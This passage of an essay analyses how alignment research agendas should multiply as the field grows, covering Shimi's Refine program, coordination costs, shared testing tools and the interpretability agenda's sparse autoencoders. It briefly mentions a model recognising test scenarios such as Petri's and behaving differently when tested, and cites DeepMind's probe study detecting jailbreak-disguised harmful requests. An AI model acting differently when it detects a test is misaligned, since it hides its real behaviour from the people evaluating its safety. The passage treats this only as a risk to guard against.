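Funders could probably have supported more small exploratory projects, but a viable agenda also needed someone to lead it. Backing an established professor was one way to get a research lead without training one. Open Philanthropy could have paid for five more centers on the scale of CHAI with the $30 million it gave OpenAI, but it knew of no other mainstream academic as senior as Russell who was as focused on these risks.

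## Attempts to multiply agendas, 2021 to 2023

In 2022 Adam Shimi, who led a team at the London alignment company Conjecture, tried to produce research leads deliberately. He thought that none of the existing agendas was a full solution and that the field needed many more people working on the problem from different angles. He based this partly on cases in the history of science in which researchers pursued competing ideas side by side for decades and eventually combined them.

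### Four levels of variety

Shimi calls this kind of variety pluralism, and distinguishes four levels at which research can have it.

| Level | What varies | When Shimi expects variety to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The methods and analogies that one researcher or school uses | Evidence is thin and scattered |
| Approach | The ways of attacking a problem that everyone defines in the same way | Evidence lies in more than one place |
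| Operationalization | The ways of making the problem concrete enough to study | Several of them are reasonably productive |
| Problem | The problem itself | Work on other problems yields evidence about the original one |

The archaeologists who reconstructed a human sacrifice in the Maya city of Tikal had variety at the individual level, combining the condition of the bones, chemical traces of where the victims came from, colonial-era texts, oral traditions, architecture and images. In alignment, MIRI and Christiano differed in operationalization, because they disagreed about what kind of AI people would have to align. The many kinds of interpretability differ mostly in approach. Shimi is wary of variety at the problem level, because researchers with several problems to choose from tend to choose the easier ones.

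His main example of variety in approach comes from Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science. When chemists first passed an electric current through water, hydrogen formed at one wire and oxygen at the other, a few inches away. If the current was splitting water molecules, it was hard to see why the two gases didn't appear in the same place. Some chemists thought the current left an excess of one ingredient around each wire. Others thought electricity carried one ingredient invisibly across the water. Still others thought the molecules formed a chain between the wires and passed their atoms along it. Johann Ritter held that each gas was a compound of water and one kind of electricity, and that the water wasn't splitting.

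The current acts on ions, electrically charged particles already present in the water. Svante Arrhenius developed this theory by drawing on three rival systems of electrochemistry. He took the charged ions from one and the idea that molecules break apart spontaneously from another. The third, Michael Faraday's, had weakened the influence of an older way of thinking about electrical attraction. Chang argues that Arrhenius could not have made the breakthrough as he did if one of these systems had driven out the others.

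This is a good reason to keep working on rival ideas, but Chang and Shimi chose the case knowing its outcome, which came more than 80 years after the first experiments. Shimi also gives examples of success with little variety, such as linguists using a single shared method to reconstruct many of the sounds of Proto-Indo-European, the lost ancestor of most European languages.

To explain the difference, Shimi compares evidence to ore. If it lies in one rich vein, researchers can all dig there, but if it lies in several veins or is scattered, they should dig in several places. He expects variety to help most at the levels of approach and operationalization. This condition is hard to apply because researchers mostly learn where the evidence is by doing the research. Shimi acknowledges that he still has to make the condition precise enough to apply to alignment, and he deliberately leaves out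 how many researchers a field has. If he is right, the number of worthwhile agendas depends on the number of separate sources of evidence, so β should fall once each source has a team.

### Refine, an incubator for new agendas

Shimi's program, Refine, was meant to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he describes three obstacles such people faced. Newcomers learned the field from established researchers and absorbed their assumptions about the problem. Many also believed, wrongly in his view, that they had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Anyone who started alone got almost no feedback.

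Shimi would therefore mentor Refine's participants as a generalist, commenting on any approach instead of supervising work on an established one. He selected participants first for resourcefulness, then for access to unusual ideas, and only then for their understanding of alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker associated with effective altruism, funded the program, which covered travel and housing and offered a stipend of about $3,000 a month.

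The program ran for three months from August 2022. The plan began with two weeks of reading and debate about how sciences make progress and what makes alignment hard. Over the next ten weeks, each participant would propose an idea and go through its assumptions and limits with Shimi. If the idea led nowhere, the participant would write it up and start on another. Otherwise the participant would pursue the questions it had raised.

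The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a great deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Five established researchers, including Steven Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, agreed to judge at least some of the results.

Shimi concluded in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that none of the five participants had met the target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Refine did better as a training program. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and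 all of them said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

Shimi attributed the failure to three mistakes. First, he had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were similar to one another and unlikely to include, say, a linguist or a sociologist. Second, he had not selected hard enough for people who wanted to start on the problem at once, could cope with working independently, generated their own ideas and learned from their errors. Each participant needed to improve in at least one of these respects. Third, the program had consisted mostly of feedback and discussion of two of his theoretical ideas, when participants needed exercises, practice at finding holes in alignment theories, and a quick tour of existing research.

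Some of these remedies conflict with Refine's original design. A tour of existing research would help newcomers avoid repeating old mistakes, but it would also expose them to the assumptions Refine was supposed to protect them from. A single generalist mentor didn't prevent this exposure either, since participants spent much of their time on that mentor's ideas.

Five participants are too few to estimate reliably how often such a program would succeed. If one participant in ten could found a new agenda, a group of five would produce none 59 percent of the time. In a field with ten people per agenda, β = 1 requires only that same rate of one in ten. Refine is therefore weak evidence against a high β, though ordinary recruits would probably found agendas less often than people selected to do so.

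Shimi was also judging the results within weeks after the program ended, and two participants soon helped found research organizations. In 2023 Leake announced, in *Orthogonal*, a nonprofit for agent foundations whose main agenda was called QACI. Writing as carado (2023), Leake explained in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* that the plan was to define a formal goal that would lead to good outcomes if an AI pursued it, and then to design an AI that takes such a goal as its input. This agenda comes much closer to what Refine was for, but it was among those that had dropped out of the Shallow Review by 2025.

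*Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced an organization working on developmental interpretability, one of the agendas that have since grown. The mathematician Daniel Murfet had established that agenda, so in this case a Refine graduate helped to scale up someone else's idea. It's hard to know how much credit Refine deserves for either outcome, since both founders might have done the same without it.

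Shimi didn't run a second cohort. He thought other training programs were doing a good job, although he didn't expect MATS, the largest, to reach people from very different backgrounds. He had also come to doubt that training people to find new directions was the right goal. In Conjecture's retrospective, he argued that it leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. That might be sensible if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas himself, but he had a plan and returned to his own research. His reasoning applies to anyone able to lead an agenda, because training new leads takes time away from research.

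### The portfolio argument

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a more general case for variety in "Pragmatic AI Safety", a 2022 series of posts. A single researcher often does best by specializing in the most promising approach, but if the whole field does the same and the approach fails, the field has no alternative ready. Because researchers' judgments tend to be correlated, sensible individual choices can easily concentrate the field on one approach, as they did for Kitcher's chemists.

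Hendrycks and Woodside give the example of early safety researchers, who focused on reinforcement learning while the wider machine learning community concentrated more on deep learning, which turned out to be at least as promising. They think that safety research on deep learning started later than it should have, and that the field could have avoided this by spreading its efforts. They recommend a few large bets and many small ones. This lets the field back agendas that suit different answers to questions such as how suddenly AI will become much more capable, without having to settle those questions first.

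An interpretability researcher objected to the comparison with investing. Investors diversify because they will give up some expected return to reduce variance. Alignment research aims to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, and steadier results have no value in themselves. The important quantity is how much each additional person reduces the risk, which depends on their skills and on whether returns in each agenda are rising or falling.

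The researcher expected returns to rise at first, because research is very hard without colleagues in the same area, and then to fall. Alignment was so much smaller than machine learning that its agendas might not yet have reached the point where returns fall. Returns might even keep rising for a long time if alignment work reduces risk only once it is fully mature. In that case, the researcher suggested, everyone should work on whatever kind of AI is most likely to become as capable as people. The researcher still favored some variety, because trying several approaches helps show which are worth more effort.

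The objection is right about variance, but the case for several agendas doesn't depend on disliking variance. In the earlier worked example, six teams of 10 did better than one team of 60 only because returns within a team eventually fell. As with Kitcher's methods that need a critical mass, increasing returns at small sizes are a reason to have few agendas in a small field, but not to keep the number fixed as the field grows. A fixed number (β = 0) would be right only if returns kept rising at any size.

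Hendrycks and Woodside also argue that safety depends on several factors that multiply together, so neglecting one of them can undo progress on the rest. If safety were the product of the effort spent on two factors, ten people divided equally would give 5 × 5 = 25, while putting all ten on one factor would give 10 × 0 = 0. This is a reason to cover every factor, but not to have many rival attempts at the same one. Once the field has covered them all, new people can strengthen the existing work. A new alignment agenda also would not provide several of the factors they mention, such as the safety culture of the laboratory that builds the AI.

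### Researchers who don't stack

Both Refine and the portfolio argument assume that more people with their own agendas would improve the field's chances. In 2023 Nate Soares agreed that talented newcomers tend to bring new directions, but found this worrying. He didn't think alignment researchers "stacked", which would mean that a team with four times as many highly skilled people would finish the job in about a quarter of the time.

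Soares meant people who can open a promising direction, not those who make incremental progress on an existing one. He observed that whenever such a person arrives, they pursue a direction of their own. Neither MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's research nor Christiano's helps the other. Wentworth's arrival didn't speed up either of them, Shimi's didn't speed up any of those three, and Kosoy's work doesn't overlap with that of the other four. Soares had tried and failed several times to get people capable of leading research to work in the same direction.

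Soares explained this by the size of the space of possible ideas. Most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them, and few have one that could plausibly lead to a solution. With so many directions available, the next person who has such an intuition will probably have a different one. A leader may find one or two people who see things similarly enough to help. With them and other support staff, the leader might work about twice as fast, but Soares saw little prospect of speeding anyone up more than that.

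In Soares's simplest model, every leader's path succeeds after 30 years, so the field gets its solution 30 years after the first leader begins, however many others start later. He called this model crude and accepted that real paths differ in length, so extra leaders save some time on average, though not necessarily much. He also suspected that the first generation might not be able to see the path that works, and that only people who had grown up with that generation's partial successes and failures might see it.

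Soares's list of examples is less independent evidence than it seems, because he counts people as leaders partly for pushing in a new direction and contrasts them with those who do incremental work. Someone equally talented who spent ten years strengthening Christiano's agenda would be less likely to appear on the list. Soares's failed attempts to get leaders to work together are better evidence, but one reader pointed out that coordinating people is a separate skill from research, and that even good managers often fail at it.

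Soares also thought the pattern was a common way for fields to begin, not a mistake. In his view, individuals set off in different directions and later generations follow whoever found something valuable. He argued that the field needs a lot of time, which is compatible with wanting many agendas.

### How long until the first success

The 30-year model is an extreme case because every path takes exactly the same time. A reader proposed the opposite extreme, in which success could come at any moment and each path takes 30 years on average. With n independent paths, the average wait for the first success is 30/n years, the same as if the researchers all worked on one path and their efforts added up perfectly.

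A model between the two is probably more realistic. Suppose that every path needs at least 10 years of groundwork, followed by a random wait that averages 20 years and is equally likely to end at any moment. The chance that one path is still waiting after t years of this second stage is e^(−t/20). The chance that n independent paths are all still waiting is e^(−nt/20), which corresponds to an average wait of 20/n years. The average time to the first success is therefore

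T = 10 + 20/n

The average time is 30 years with one path, 15 with four, and 11 with twenty. The first few extra paths save the most time, and even a thousand could not bring the average below 10 years.

Helpers can also shorten the groundwork. If they double the speed of every path, as Soares thought possible, all of these times halve.

| Independent paths | Average time, leaders alone | Average time, speed doubled | Chance of success within 10 years, speed doubled |
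|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 15 years | 39% |
| 4 | 15 years | 7.5 years | 86% |
| 20 | 11 years | 5.5 years | more than 99% |

Leaders working alone have no chance of success within 10 years, no matter how many there are. Doubling the speed of one path shortens the average time as much as adding three more leaders, and it helps more when the deadline is short. If the first 10 years consist mostly of work that helpers can do, such as building tools or running experiments, some newcomers should join existing agendas before others start new ones.

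This affects the size of each team more than it affects β. Suppose three helpers double a leader's speed and any more add nothing. Eight people would then succeed after 10 years on average if they formed two teams of four, 12.5 years if each worked alone, and 15 years if they all joined one team. With 80 people, the averages are 5.5, 10.25 and 15 years. Teams of four are always the best of these options, so the number of agendas should grow in proportion to headcount, provided that one newcomer in four can lead. If only one in forty can, most newcomers will have no leader they can usefully help.

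Here too, paths that share an assumption help less. If they all depend on one discovery that nobody has made, the first success may take nearly as long with twenty paths as with one. The model also assumes that every path eventually works, but some readers thought that most current directions never would, which would make extra paths more valuable. If each path has a 10 percent chance of ever succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34 percent with four paths and 88 percent with twenty.

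### The best of many tries

Another reply to Soares considered how good the best result would be, rather than when it would arrive. A few scientific ideas turn out to be worth vastly more than the rest, so the value of such ideas may have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme results are rare but not negligibly so. One reader simulated such a distribution and found that the expected best result rose roughly in proportion to the number of tries. The reader accepted that each try might still need a minimum amount of time.

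The gain from more tries depends on how heavy the tail is. In a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example, the chance that a result exceeds x is x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. For α above 1, the expected best of n results grows approximately as n^(1/α). Ten times as many tries therefore make the expected best result about eight times as good if α is 1.1, but only about three times as good if α is 2. The gain is smaller still for a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal, where going from 10 tries to 100 raises the expected best result from about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

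The heavy-tails argument for more agendas has a limit in alignment, because an agenda's value is how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and that chance can't fall below zero. Once one agenda has removed most of the risk, even a much better one can add little. The calculation also draws every new agenda from the same distribution as the old ones. If the most promising ideas attract researchers first, the hundredth agenda is less likely to produce an extreme result than the tenth. Heavy tails are a good reason to fund unusual agendas while the existing ones look inadequate, but they don't justify adding agendas in proportion to headcount forever.

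### Agendas that absorb people

Other readers thought that Soares had described only part of the field. One pointed to interpretability and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. Both had grown substantially and had several groups working on them in 2023. This reader considered them less preparadigmatic than the agendas on Soares's list and easier to divide among many people, but acknowledged that Soares valued them less. Whether alignment researchers stack therefore depends partly on which agendas one thinks could work. Someone who expects only new theory to solve the problem will see little benefit in experimental agendas being able to use more people.

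The same reader suggested that a direction may be unproductive if its founder has tried for many years to interest others and failed, since good directions should gradually attract people. This is a reasonable but weak signal, because other researchers have some ability to judge whether an idea is productive. But people also choose agendas based on jobs, publications and how quickly they can learn to contribute, and a difficult mathematical agenda does badly on all three. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has stayed very small, which could mean that it isn't promising or that few people can do the work.

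Agendas may fail to build on one another partly because of habits that the field could change. One reader complained that on the online forums where many alignment researchers publish, inventing a new framework is more fun and wins more approval than building on someone else's. Academic reviewers would often reject a paper that ignored earlier work. Another reader said that many newcomers had research ideas of their own but thought they had to fit into someone else's to get paid. Both could be true of different people. If so, a funder who wanted more agendas would have to avoid rewarding new names for old ideas.

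Even agendas that are never combined can help later researchers. A newcomer who knows only that advanced AI might be dangerous has to consider a long list of obvious questions, such as whether there is an easy way around the problem. If others have already explored these questions, the newcomer can read their results and start closer to a solution, even while disagreeing with all of them. This would shorten the 10 years of groundwork in the model above for later paths, but only if earlier researchers publish what they tried and why it failed.

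AI progress may also make the field easier to divide. As models become more capable, researchers can test on real systems what they once had to argue about in theory, and it should become clearer which directions deserve more people. Newcomers would then have more reason to join an existing agenda, which would lower β even if nobody planned it.

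## Coordination costs within and between agendas

When someone joins an existing agenda, the team has to train them and keep them informed. Someone who starts a new agenda avoids most of this overhead, but may repeat other people's work or get results that nobody else can use. The best value of β therefore depends partly on which of these problems worsens faster as the field grows.

### Counting the links

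In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Frederick Brooks (1974) argues that ten people can do a ten-month job in one month only if they can divide it up and never need to talk, as when they pick cotton. If each of n people has to coordinate with each of the others, they have n(n−1)/2 links to maintain, so two people have one link and four have six. Each person also needs training, and that effort grows in proportion to n. On complex software, the extra communication can outweigh the benefit of dividing the work, so adding people makes the project take longer.

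As evidence, Brooks cites Joel Aron's study of nine large systems at IBM. Each programmer wrote about 10,000 instructions a year on systems that required very little interaction between programmers, but only 1,500 on systems that required a lot. The second group may also have been harder to write, so communication probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The table below applies the formula to 600 alignment researchers. The top two rows count one link for each pair of colleagues in an agenda and one for each pair of agendas. In the bottom two rows, colleagues work in teams of five, and each pair of teams in an agenda needs only one link.

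| Arrangement | Links within agendas | Links between agendas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agendas of 60 people | 17,700 | 45 | 17,745 |
| 60 agendas of 10 people | 2,700 | 1,770 | 4,470 |
| 10 agendas of 60, in teams of five | 1,860 | 45 | 1,905 |
| 60 agendas of 10, in teams of five | 1,260 | 1,770 | 3,030 |

In the top two rows, splitting the field into small agendas removes three quarters of the links. But this comparison assumes that a link between two agendas takes the same work as a link between two colleagues, who already share a method and a vocabulary. If a link between agendas takes about nine times as much work, the two arrangements require the same total work.

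We can also find the number of agendas that keeps the total effort lowest. If a link between agendas takes k times as much work as one between colleagues, the total for H people in N equal agendas is

H²/(2N) − H/2 + kN(N−1)/2

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives H² = kN²(2N − 1), so N is approximately (H²/2k)^(1/3). For 600 people, the best number of agendas is about 57 if k is 1 and 26 if k is 10. In both cases N grows as H to the power 2/3, so β is about 0.67. These numbers are best only if the sole aim is to minimize time spent on communication, which is at most a small part of the field's goals.

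The result reverses in the bottom two rows of the table because large agendas can avoid most of their internal links by working in small teams. Brooks says that the largest useful number of people depends on how many independent subtasks a project has. An experimental agenda with many models and behaviors to test probably has plenty, but a mathematical theory may have few, since a change to one definition can affect every proof.

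An agenda can also grow too quickly. V. S. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories, whom Brooks quotes, estimated that a large project can add about 30 percent to its staff each year before growth strains the informal connections through which people share information. The alignment field has grown by 21 to 26 percent a year, so the average agenda would stay under this limit even if nobody started another one, but an agenda that suddenly became popular might exceed it.

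### What agendas lose by working apart

Sixty groups that ignore one another spend no time on communication, but they waste research effort as a result. The 2023 Shallow Review complained that the field had almost no common knowledge of what everyone was doing and why. People often didn't know which ideas others had abandoned or renamed, or how one piece of work related to another.

One result is repeated work. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior, wrote its own software for running these tests while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was developing a similar system. People have even repeated each other's attempts to map the field. When a researcher at CHAI posted *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a commenter replied that their group had done something similar the year before. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*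 links to 18 other reviews, lists and guides. Some repetition is useful, because we have more reason to trust a result that two groups reach independently, but that hardly applies to building the same software twice.

Groups may also give one idea several names. In 2025 several groups tried prompting a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it would not learn to misbehave more generally. Two called this inoculation prompting, and another called its version recontextualization. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* puts them in one agenda, but anyone who searched for only one name could have missed relevant work. Broader terms vary too, and some academics write about "steerability" where others would write about alignment.

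Failures often go unrecorded. MIRI's secrecy about its largest program is the best-known case, but more ordinarily, a small agenda's only researcher takes another job, and nobody else may know enough to explain what went wrong. A newcomer with a similar idea then can't easily tell whether the earlier idea failed or was never properly tested.

Small agendas also have trouble finding qualified critics. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety found technical critiques "somewhat rare", but says it probably missed many. According to the Alignment Journal, a new academic journal for the field, work on online forums seldom gets deep expert review unless it is very popular. The organizers of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, used about 2.5 reviewers per paper for its proceedings. In an agenda of three people, every potential reviewer is a colleague of the author, and outsiders may need weeks to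 learn enough to find a serious mistake.

This shortage is mainly of people who understand the work and have time to read it, and it has little to do with money. Reviews for ODYSSEY cost about $850 per paper, and the Alignment Journal expects to spend about $3,000. The journal estimates that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so even the more expensive reviews would add at most 6 percent.

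Results from different agendas can be hard to compare. When UK AISI released a shared collection of tests, it noted that organizations testing AI models lacked common standards of measurement. Two groups might both report how often a model deceives people, but use different tasks and definitions of deception. Common tests can fix this for groups that study the same models, but they can't establish whether a theorem about idealized agents is worth more than a tool for monitoring today's systems.

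Finally, someone has to evaluate each agenda before it is funded. The Alignment Project, a grant program run by UK AISI, received more than 800 applications in its first round, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed all of them, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received grants, fewer than one for every 13 applications.

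Evaluating a research agenda thoroughly takes a long time. Open Philanthropy's program officer spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda in 2016 and still doubted the result. At 100 hours each, evaluating 10 agendas would take 1,000 hours and evaluating 60 would take 6,000, or about three years of one person's work. The total time depends much more on the number of agendas than on the number of people working on them. The evaluators are often senior researchers who could otherwise supervise newcomers.

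### Shared foundations or convincing results

Researchers disagree about how to bring agendas closer together. In 2022 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the field should deliberately examine its agendas' foundations. In most sciences, experiments eventually show which rival theories are wrong. Alignment researchers can't run the decisive experiment, because it requires an AI far more capable than today's, and they may not get a second try. Someone can therefore make steady progress on an agenda for years without learning whether its basic assumptions are true.

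The writer suggested that researchers state their assumptions more clearly, that others look for flaws in them, and that the field hold conferences on the subject. The aim was to agree on whether a given agenda, if it succeeded, would contribute meaningfully to aligning a very capable AI, not on which agenda was best. John Wentworth had similarly advised researchers in a preparadigmatic field to spend a lot of effort explaining their way of thinking, because they can't assume that anyone else shares it.

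The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa thinks this advice rests on a misreading of Kuhn. On Kwa's reading, an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that people with other approaches already consider important, rather than through researchers explaining their ideas to each other until everyone settles on a weighted average. Kwa suggests that researchers find out which problems matter to people as different as Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks, then work on those problems in their own way. A result that impresses all of them would be evidence that there is something right about the approach behind it.

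MIRI's history supports Kwa somewhat, since Open Philanthropy increased its funding after MIRI published its work on logical induction. A strong result seems to have been more persuasive than a long explanation, although one funder's change of mind is weak evidence.

Kwa's proposal works best where people agree on what counts as a solution. Suppose a new training method stops every current model from deceiving its users. Someone who thinks that evidence from today's models carries over to much more capable ones would be impressed, but someone who expects those models to behave differently might not be. As a reader of the forum post pointed out, researchers therefore first need to settle how far such evidence carries over. The reader thought senior researchers should spend their time on this question rather than on judging individual agendas, and that plausible agendas should go ahead.

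The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kwa also wants researchers to talk to people outside their own agendas, but mainly to choose problems. The writer on the forum accepts that examining foundations takes people away from research, and that one influential person's mistake could lead the field to reject a good approach. A reasonable compromise is for the researchers on each agenda to publish a short statement of what it assumes and what result would show that it had failed. This takes far less time than reaching a consensus, and makes it easier for others to recognize a convincing result.

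### What has made coordination cheaper

Some coordination costs have fallen because researchers now share more places, software and publications. In the 1970s, MIT's Thomas Allen found that engineers communicated much less the farther apart their desks were. Few of those more than about 50 meters apart discussed technical matters at least once a week. Shared offices such as the London Initiative for Safe AI bring people with different agendas within that distance. Allen's finding suggests that these offices help, but it doesn't measure how much they help a field that does much of its talking online. Researchers also meet at events such as the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026), which followed similar workshops in five other cities.

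The best evidence of a direct saving comes from Inspect, UK AISI's free software for testing AI models. Its developers released it in May 2024, and more than 50 people had contributed by later that year. UK AISI says the number had passed 240 by June 2026. Apollo Research gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and now builds all its new tests on Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* mentions Inspect's secure environments for testing AI agents and how quickly its developers answered questions and added features. Apollo estimated that some of the features would have taken it months to build.

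Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, recorded about 1.9 million downloads of Inspect in a single month, but the number of users must be far smaller because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. The 15 accounts the site lists as most active in proposing changes to the code made 1,316 proposals, and three of those accounts made 1,000 of them. Depending on so few people keeps coordination within the project simple, but many organizations would have a problem if those developers left.

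A shared resource can become harder to maintain as more people contribute to it. Arcadia's *Inspect Evals* reports that this happened as Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run on Inspect, grew, mainly because someone had to review each proposed change. Arcadia sometimes paid contractors from its own budget to keep up. Generality Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the collection, accepts code only from people it has approved in advance (Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*). Others can still report problems, or list their own tests in a public register while keeping the code outside the main collection. The register lets the collection grow without a small group of maintainers having to check everything.

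Anthropic's Petri is a shared tool for testing how models behave in long simulated conversations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and reported that other groups, including UK AISI, had used the tool in their research. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (*Donating open source Petri*). This should make it easier for rival companies to accept Petri's results, since a company that sells models no longer controls the test.

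Annual reviews help people find related work, but they take more effort as the field grows. For the 2025 edition of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the reviewers collected about 3,300 links, asked 10 friends to read the draft and then sent it to 50 researchers for comment. They tried using AI to sort the papers into agendas, but the results weren't very good, so they checked the links by hand, which they expect will eventually become impractical. The review's figures don't show how often it helped readers avoid repeating work or find collaborators.

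The Alignment Journal aims to provide more of the criticism that small agendas lack. MacKinlay and Riedel argue in *An Alignment Journal* that existing journals and conferences don't have suitable reviewers for some kinds of alignment work. They plan to pay reviewers and to publish a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper, including its weaknesses. The journal also asks for negative results, such as failed attempts to formalize an idea, when the researcher can explain the failure. In 2026 it began inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The first issue of its forerunner's proceedings had nine papers (ILIAD, 2025), and the journal is too new for anyone to judge its effect.

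If shared tools make agendas easier to start, the field can support more of them. In the earlier example, each agenda needed three people for start-up work, and the best team size was about 10. Halving the start-up work would reduce the best size to about 6.5, so a field of 600 people should have about 92 equally promising agendas instead of 60. If the start-up work halved while the field grew from 60 people to 600, the best number of agendas would rise from 6 to 92, which gives a β of about 1.2. Software like Inspect can't reduce start-up work this way in agent foundations, where starting an agenda mostly means working out new ideas.

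### When coordination does harm

Coordination does harm when it leads everyone to make the same mistake. Zollman's fully connected groups could abandon the better method because everyone reacted to the same misleading results. Several groups deciding whether to continue with a new agenda can have a similar problem.

Suppose five groups can each run a small trial of the same agenda, and each trial has a 20 percent chance of giving the wrong answer, whether the agenda is good or bad. If the groups decide separately, the agenda continues as long as one of them supports it.

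| How the groups decide | Chance of dropping a good agenda | Chance of keeping a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own trial | 0.03% | 67% |
| All follow the first trial | 20% | 20% |
| All run trials, then follow the majority | 6% | 6% |

If five groups test agendas and never compare results, they almost never lose a good agenda, but they keep most of the bad ones. If the other four groups follow the first group's trial, they save much of the work by not running their own, but the whole field becomes as unreliable as one group. Sharing results after every group has finished makes both errors less likely than following the first trial does. The best choice depends on which error is worse. If good agendas are rare and continuing bad ones takes few resources, the field should accept more disagreement.

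Common tests can also give everyone the same blind spot. Anthropic notes that a model may behave differently when it realizes it is being tested. If models learned to recognize Petri's scenarios, every group that relied on Petri could wrongly conclude that those models were safe. Groups with their own tests would be less likely to all make this mistake at once, even if each test were worse. Some of the repeated work that shared tools eliminate therefore helped protect against shared errors.

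A single respected journal carries a similar risk. MacKinlay and Riedel acknowledge that theirs could become a bottleneck where researchers compete for status. Agendas that its editors don't understand might then attract fewer people. As one planned safeguard, reviewers would receive an AI-written report on a paper only after submitting their own reviews, so that it couldn't influence their first judgment (Alignment Journal). Funders could do the same for agendas by having each evaluator record a rating before seeing anyone else's.

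## What happened when many researchers joined one agenda, 2020 to 2026

Interpretability is one of the largest alignment agendas, and many of its researchers joined work that others had begun. Its history is probably the best available evidence of what a field gains when more people join an existing agenda.

The agenda in its current form dates from 2020, when Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues published *Zoom In*. They proposed to explain an image-recognition network by tracing its neurons and the connections between them. The Shallow Reviews estimate that about 80 people were doing this kind of reverse engineering by 2023 and 100 to 200 by 2025. By then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had interpretability teams, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, and six of the 15 alignment organizations founded in 2024 worked on interpretability. Astral Codex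 Ten's *The Story So Far* estimates that tens of millions of dollars went into the field. Much of this effort went into one method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A neuron in these networks is a unit that outputs a single number. Olah and Cammarata's group found neurons that responded to things with no obvious connection, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. In Astral Codex Ten's example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 "bread".

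A network with 512 neurons has 130,816 such pairs, so it could store far more concepts than it has neurons. The drawback is that concepts can interfere with each other. If neurons are either on or off, a text about a cat on a chair turns on all three neurons, and so does a text about a cat eating bread. The scheme works only if few concepts are present at once.

Researchers train an SAE to undo this mixing. Let x be the list of numbers that describes a network's activity at one point. The SAE computes a much longer list f, then uses f to reconstruct x:

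f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of entries in f that are not zero)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many entries at once. Each entry of f is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The formula doesn't require a feature to match a concept that the network uses. Researchers hoped that the shortest accurate description of the network's activity would also be the meaningful one.

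Early results were encouraging. In 2023 Anthropic researchers applied SAEs to a very small language model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, the model had 512 neurons and the SAEs had between about 2,000 and 100,000 features. The neurons were incomprehensible, but many of the features each seemed to mean one specific thing.

Larger versions followed quickly. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The start-up Goodfire built an interface that let people change a model's behavior by adjusting its features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that SAEs had been the "hot topic" of this kind of interpretability for a year and a half, but that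 few researchers had rigorously compared them with simpler methods.

### DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a comparison. They wanted to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity, including requests disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards. The simpler method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with weights fitted to labeled examples. The alternative used one SAE feature or a set of up to 50.

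The team expected the SAE to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe can use any pattern in its training data, including accidental ones, while a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections. The training set included four jailbreaks, and the test set included two different ones. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

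On unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe gave a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99.9 percent of the time. No single SAE feature could separate the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

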